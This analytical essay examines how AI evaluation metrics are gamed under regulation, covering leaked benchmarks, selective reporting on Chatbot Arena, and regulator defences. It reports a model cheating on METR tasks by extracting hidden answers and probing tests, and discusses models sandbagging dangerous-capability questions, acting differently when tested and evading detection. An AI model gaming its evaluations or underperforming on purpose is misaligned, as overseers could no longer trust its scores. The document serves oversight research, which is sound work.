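When a regulator attaches consequences to a score, developers have a reason to improve the score even if the model becomes no safer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who arguably had the idea first, warned that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the most quoted version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997 when writing about audits of British universities.

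People now use "Goodhart's law" for several kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a metric to fail

Regressional Goodhart requires no bad behaviour. A model's score $M$ is its true safety $G$ plus some measurement error $E$, so choosing the models with the best scores also means choosing those with the luckiest errors. If $G$ and $E$ are unrelated and both follow bell curves, a model that scores $m$ units above average has an expected safety of

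$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\times m$$

units above average. If true safety and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A regulator should then expect a model two units above average on the metric to be only one unit above average in safety. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score should expect that version to do worse on a fresh test.

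*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which is to shrink each score towards the average by the fraction above. This helps a regulator compare a model with a fixed limit, but not choose between two models tested equally well, because shrinking both scores leaves them in the same order.

The correction also relies on the errors following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak version of the law in that case. If very large errors are common enough, however, the highest scores can be associated with worse outcomes. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1,000 models take a safety test. Their true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the test adds an ordinary error of about two points. Twenty of the models also had the answers in their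 training data, which adds 40 points to their scores. Nearly all of the ten highest scorers will come from these twenty, and the true scores of those ten will average about 58, compared with about 77 for the ten safest models.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. A benchmark whose answer key is wrong for 20% of its questions has a similar flaw. Up to about 80%, better models get higher scores. Beyond that, a model can raise its score only by matching the key's wrong answers, so the top scores go to models that have memorised the key.

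In the causal kind, the regulator's own action breaks the link. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, length predicts quality until someone rewards length, and then answers get longer without getting better. The same could happen with disclaimers in a safety comparison. AILuminate passes medical advice that comes with a disclaimer, so a developer could train a model to add one to every answer and outscore a competing model that gives more careful advice.

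In adversarial Goodhart, someone knows which metric the regulator will use and wants a different outcome than the regulator does. A developer seeking the EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models could train its new model to fail the biology questions in the comparison while keeping the rest of its biology knowledge. An adversary can also exploit the other mechanisms, for instance by repeating a noisy test until the model gets a good score by chance.

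### Publishing the best of many scores

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately, then release the one with the best score without disclosing the other results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

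To measure how much this helped, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best result. The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated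 scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes arrive.

A simple calculation suggests a gain between these figures. The highest score among 27 identical copies should be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. The margins for the two Aya copies imply a standard error of about ten points, and so a gain of about 20. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about five points and a gain of about ten. Either gain would be enough to move a model past several competing models.

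LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model. That is a fair defence when the versions really differ, although the version with the most votes may not be the safest. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three. For a regulator, publishing every attempt is the better rule, because it works even when retesting is expensive. The FDA has a similar rule for failed bioequivalence studies, although manufacturers have to submit them only to the agency.

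Companies can also train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation, measured on ordinary models, may not hold for models trained to do well on the test, so the effect on Arena itself is uncertain.

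### Benchmarks that leak

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix bugs in real open-source software. OpenAI's February audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found faulty tests and leaked problems. It also shows how a leak raises a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and official fix from only its ID.

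Models can be trained on the benchmark's tasks without anyone cheating, because the tasks come from public software that many developers use as training data. A comparison between two models on such a benchmark therefore partly measures which one was trained on more of the test.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

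The 80.3% looks too high beside those figures. Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers mostly chose this label for 9.4% of the benchmark. In about another 25%, the tests or instructions could cause a correct solution to fail. If models could not pass any of these without cheating, the highest legitimate score would be about 75%. Models that scored higher may have guessed the unstated requirements or found them somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

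### How to count a cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

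| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a regulator had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a reference model with a 20-hour horizon, the new model would have looked less capable under the first rule and far more capable under the other two.

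The right rule for scoring a cheat depends on the decision being made. A buyer who wants working software should count it as a failure. A regulator worried about hacking might count it as evidence of skill, because breaking into a test's hidden files is small-scale hacking. The regulator has to choose the rule before seeing the results. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same rule could still get different scores.

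A falling rate of detected cheating wouldn't prove that models were cheating less. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Volkswagen's second calibration

The best-known case of gaming a regulator's test is Volkswagen's. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the allegations covered roughly 482,000 diesel cars sold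 in the United States since 2008, and that Volkswagen admitted the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification.

More precise laboratory instruments wouldn't have exposed the fraud, because the cars really were clean during the test. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Tricks that need a second model

Developers can game comparison metrics in some ways that don't work on fixed limits. For example, the EU Code requires a new model's benchmark scores to be no higher than its reference model's, so a developer benefits from getting the highest possible scores out of the reference model. Suppose the reference model would normally score 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge, but careful prompting raises this to 66%. A new model that scores 65% with ordinary prompting would then pass.

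European carmakers had a similar incentive. In 2017, the Commission proposed that new cars in 2025 should emit 15% less carbon dioxide than in 2021, as measured by a new test, so higher figures for 2021 would make the target easier to meet. The campaign group Transport & Environment quoted the Commission's warning that an inflated starting point would substantially weaken the targets. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that the Joint Research Centre examined 114 datasets and found that carmakers' declared emissions averaged 4.5% above the measured ones. Under the old test, the declared values had usually been about 4% lower. The carmakers denied any trickery. If the starting point were 4.5% too high, a 15% cut on paper would be a real cut of only about 11%.

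A developer could also choose tests on which the two models look alike. Take the formula from NIST's guidance that ties the chance of a right answer to ability minus difficulty, and suppose the reference has an ability of 1 and the new model an ability of 2:

| Questions | Difficulty | Reference | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −3 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Medium | 1.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
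| Very hard | 6 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

With an equivalence margin of two points and enough questions, the new model passes on both the easy and the hard test, even though its odds of correctly answering a given question are 2.7 times the reference's. A regulator could prevent this by requiring tests on which the reference scores within a middle range, such as 30% to 70%, or by setting the margin in odds instead of percentage points. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that developers could cherry-pick benchmarks under their own selection criteria, and would give whoever runs the scheme the final say.

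A company could game a measure of agreement such as CAPA by training one model to imitate another. Suppose it has modified someone else's model and doesn't want the result to count as new. It could train the modified model on the original's answers to the comparison questions. The two models might then agree on 98% of those questions but only 75% of fresh ones. A regulator that had fresh questions could detect this by comparing the two figures.

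If a regulator makes approval cheaper for models similar to an approved one, developers across the industry have a reason to build similar models, whose errors will be correlated. Suppose that five companies each sell one model, and that an attack has a 10% chance of defeating each model's safeguards. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that an attack defeats all five is 1 in 100,000. If the models are effectively copies, the chance is 1 in 10. An attack defeats the same number of models on average in both cases, so testing each model individually wouldn't reveal the difference. There seems to be no public case of developers imitating a reference model or converging on one to satisfy a regulator, but few regulators have offered a reward for doing so yet.

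### Which defences work?

Hidden questions make it much harder to memorise answers, and NIST's new testing programme relies on them. But if the evaluator reaches the model through its developer's online service, the developer receives every question. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models on Arena can collect all the prompts sent to them. An evaluator therefore needs either a copy of the model to run on its own computers or a binding promise that the developer won't keep the questions.

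Developers can also use their scores to infer what a secret test rewards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The simulated developers couldn't see how much weight each benchmark gave to skills such as coding or safety, but they could revise their guesses after each round of scores. Hiding the tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, and its customers' needs are assumed, but it suggests that keeping a test secret won't fix it if it measures the wrong thing. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that even on Arena, where visitors keep asking new questions, models can overfit to popular formats and subjects.

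Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but good questions take a lot of work to produce. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and at least 82 of the 500 they kept were still faulty. When the questions change, the regulator also has to rerun the reference model, because its score on the old questions is no longer a fair comparison.

Using several metrics helps when their errors differ. In the earlier example, a model that scored two units above average on one test had an expected safety one unit above average. If its mean score is two units above average across three tests of the same quality with unrelated errors, its expected safety rises to 1.5 units above average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.2. Three refusal tests built from similar prompts would therefore add little. Manheim and Garrabrant also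 expect several metrics together to have much the same problems as one, since a developer can optimise for the whole set.

Rerunning the tests is a good way for a regulator to check what developers report. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better capability score with the method the developer claims to have used, the regulator's score should count. This would catch a developer that made little effort to get its model to perform well, but not one that had trained the model to fail, because the model would fail for the regulator too. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it.

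A surprise audit can show whether customers get the product that was tested. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for cheating software to its own tests, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). An AI regulator could open ordinary customer accounts without warning and repeat part of the official test. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on Arena's leaderboard matched the one the company sold. The main drawback is false alarms, since the same model can give different answers through a website and a programming interface for innocent reasons.

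Audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If a regulator audits one model in ten and each audit has a 50% chance of detecting cheating, a company that cheats has a 5% chance of being caught. A company that cares only about money will then cheat unless the fine is about 20 times what it stands to gain. Large fines are hard to justify for leaks such as those in SWE-bench, which may be accidental. A sensible rule would cancel any contaminated score, whatever the cause, and impose fines only when there is evidence of intent, such as a second calibration.

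Expiry dates limit how long a compromised metric can do harm. SWE-Bench Pro went from hard to nearly exhausted in eight months, so an annual review could have come too late. This favours the six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. But frequent changes make it harder for developers to plan, and a regulator would have to say whether a result still counts once its test has expired.

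### Does reputation keep developers honest?

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that developers have a natural reason not to underperform on purpose, because they advertise their models with the same benchmarks and a low score would make the product look bad. A company that tests 27 versions privately on Arena clearly cares about getting a good public score, which supports one point of their argument.

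The argument is strongest for a company's flagship model on tests of general ability. It is weaker for models just above the threshold, because a small drop in performance would put them below it. Under the study's principal-component formula, a model that scores 1.05 would fall below the illustrative threshold of 0.99 if it lost two percentage points (about four questions) on GPQA-diamond. Few customers would notice, and the company would avoid the systemic-risk duties unless they applied for another reason, such as training compute.

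A company might also avoid the loss by giving different scores to different audiences. Developers already choose their own settings for launch tables, so a company could advertise a high score obtained with the best prompts and give the regulator a lower one from the official procedure. Concern for its reputation would deter the company only if the official score were public and customers took notice of it. Publishing official scores beside the advertised ones would strengthen the deterrent with little effort.

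On dangerous skills, reputation often pushes the other way. No company loses ordinary customers because its model is poor at designing pathogens, and a low score there makes the model look safer. The argument therefore gives little reason to trust low scores in the EU Code's comparisons for biological or chemical risk. (Hobbhahn and colleagues made it about general capability benchmarks, where it is more convincing.)

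### Secrecy and the right to contest

A developer that fails a hidden test may reasonably ask to see the questions. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them. If a regulator had used those tasks in secret, a developer might have failed because of a faulty task and been unable to prove it. But showing the questions to every developer that complains would soon end the secrecy.

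One compromise is to prepare two equivalent sets of hidden questions. The regulator would base its decision on the first set. If the developer appealed, the regulator would show the developer that set and the model's answers, retire the questions and retest on the second set. Each appeal would use up a set, so the regulator would need a limit or a fee to discourage developers from appealing just to study the test. Questions about weapons are too dangerous to hand over, so an independent expert with security clearance could check the disputed items instead. Having to accept the expert's word is a weaker right than seeing the questions, but it is probably the most the developer can have without spreading the information.

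The public also needs some protection from secrecy, since a private evaluator might be careless or too close to the developer. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when developers pay them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator should have its own legal right to publish a result.

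### When rankings survive

Some researchers think gaming does limited damage to comparisons. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that rankings of machine-learning models have repeatedly carried over from one benchmark to another. They cite *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), which found that models kept their ranking from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, on a dataset designed to contrast with it. LMArena claims that the advantage from private testing fades with new votes, which would also limit the damage.

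Rankings can stay correct when scores are inflated. If leaked questions add ten points to every model's score, the models are still in the right order even though every score is wrong. A regulator could still identify the most advanced models, but could not rely on a fixed limit of 70%.

The reply fails when some developers game the test more than others. A company that publishes the best of 27 results gains an advantage over a rival that has only one result to publish. Rankings are also less reliable when models are closely matched, as the two identical copies of Aya showed. Most of the evidence comes from capability tests, and Desai and colleagues showed that a ranking on one refusal test may not carry over to another even if nobody has gamed either.

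Past evidence may also be too reassuring because, until recently, a high score brought mainly prestige and sales. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the damage depends on how much effort goes into optimising the metric. If a score can spare a company an outside evaluation or keep it out of the systemic-risk class, a company near the threshold may work much harder to change its score by a few points. A regulator could gauge this effect by retesting models on both sides of the threshold with new questions and checking whether scores changed more for models that had narrowly qualified for lighter treatment than for the rest.
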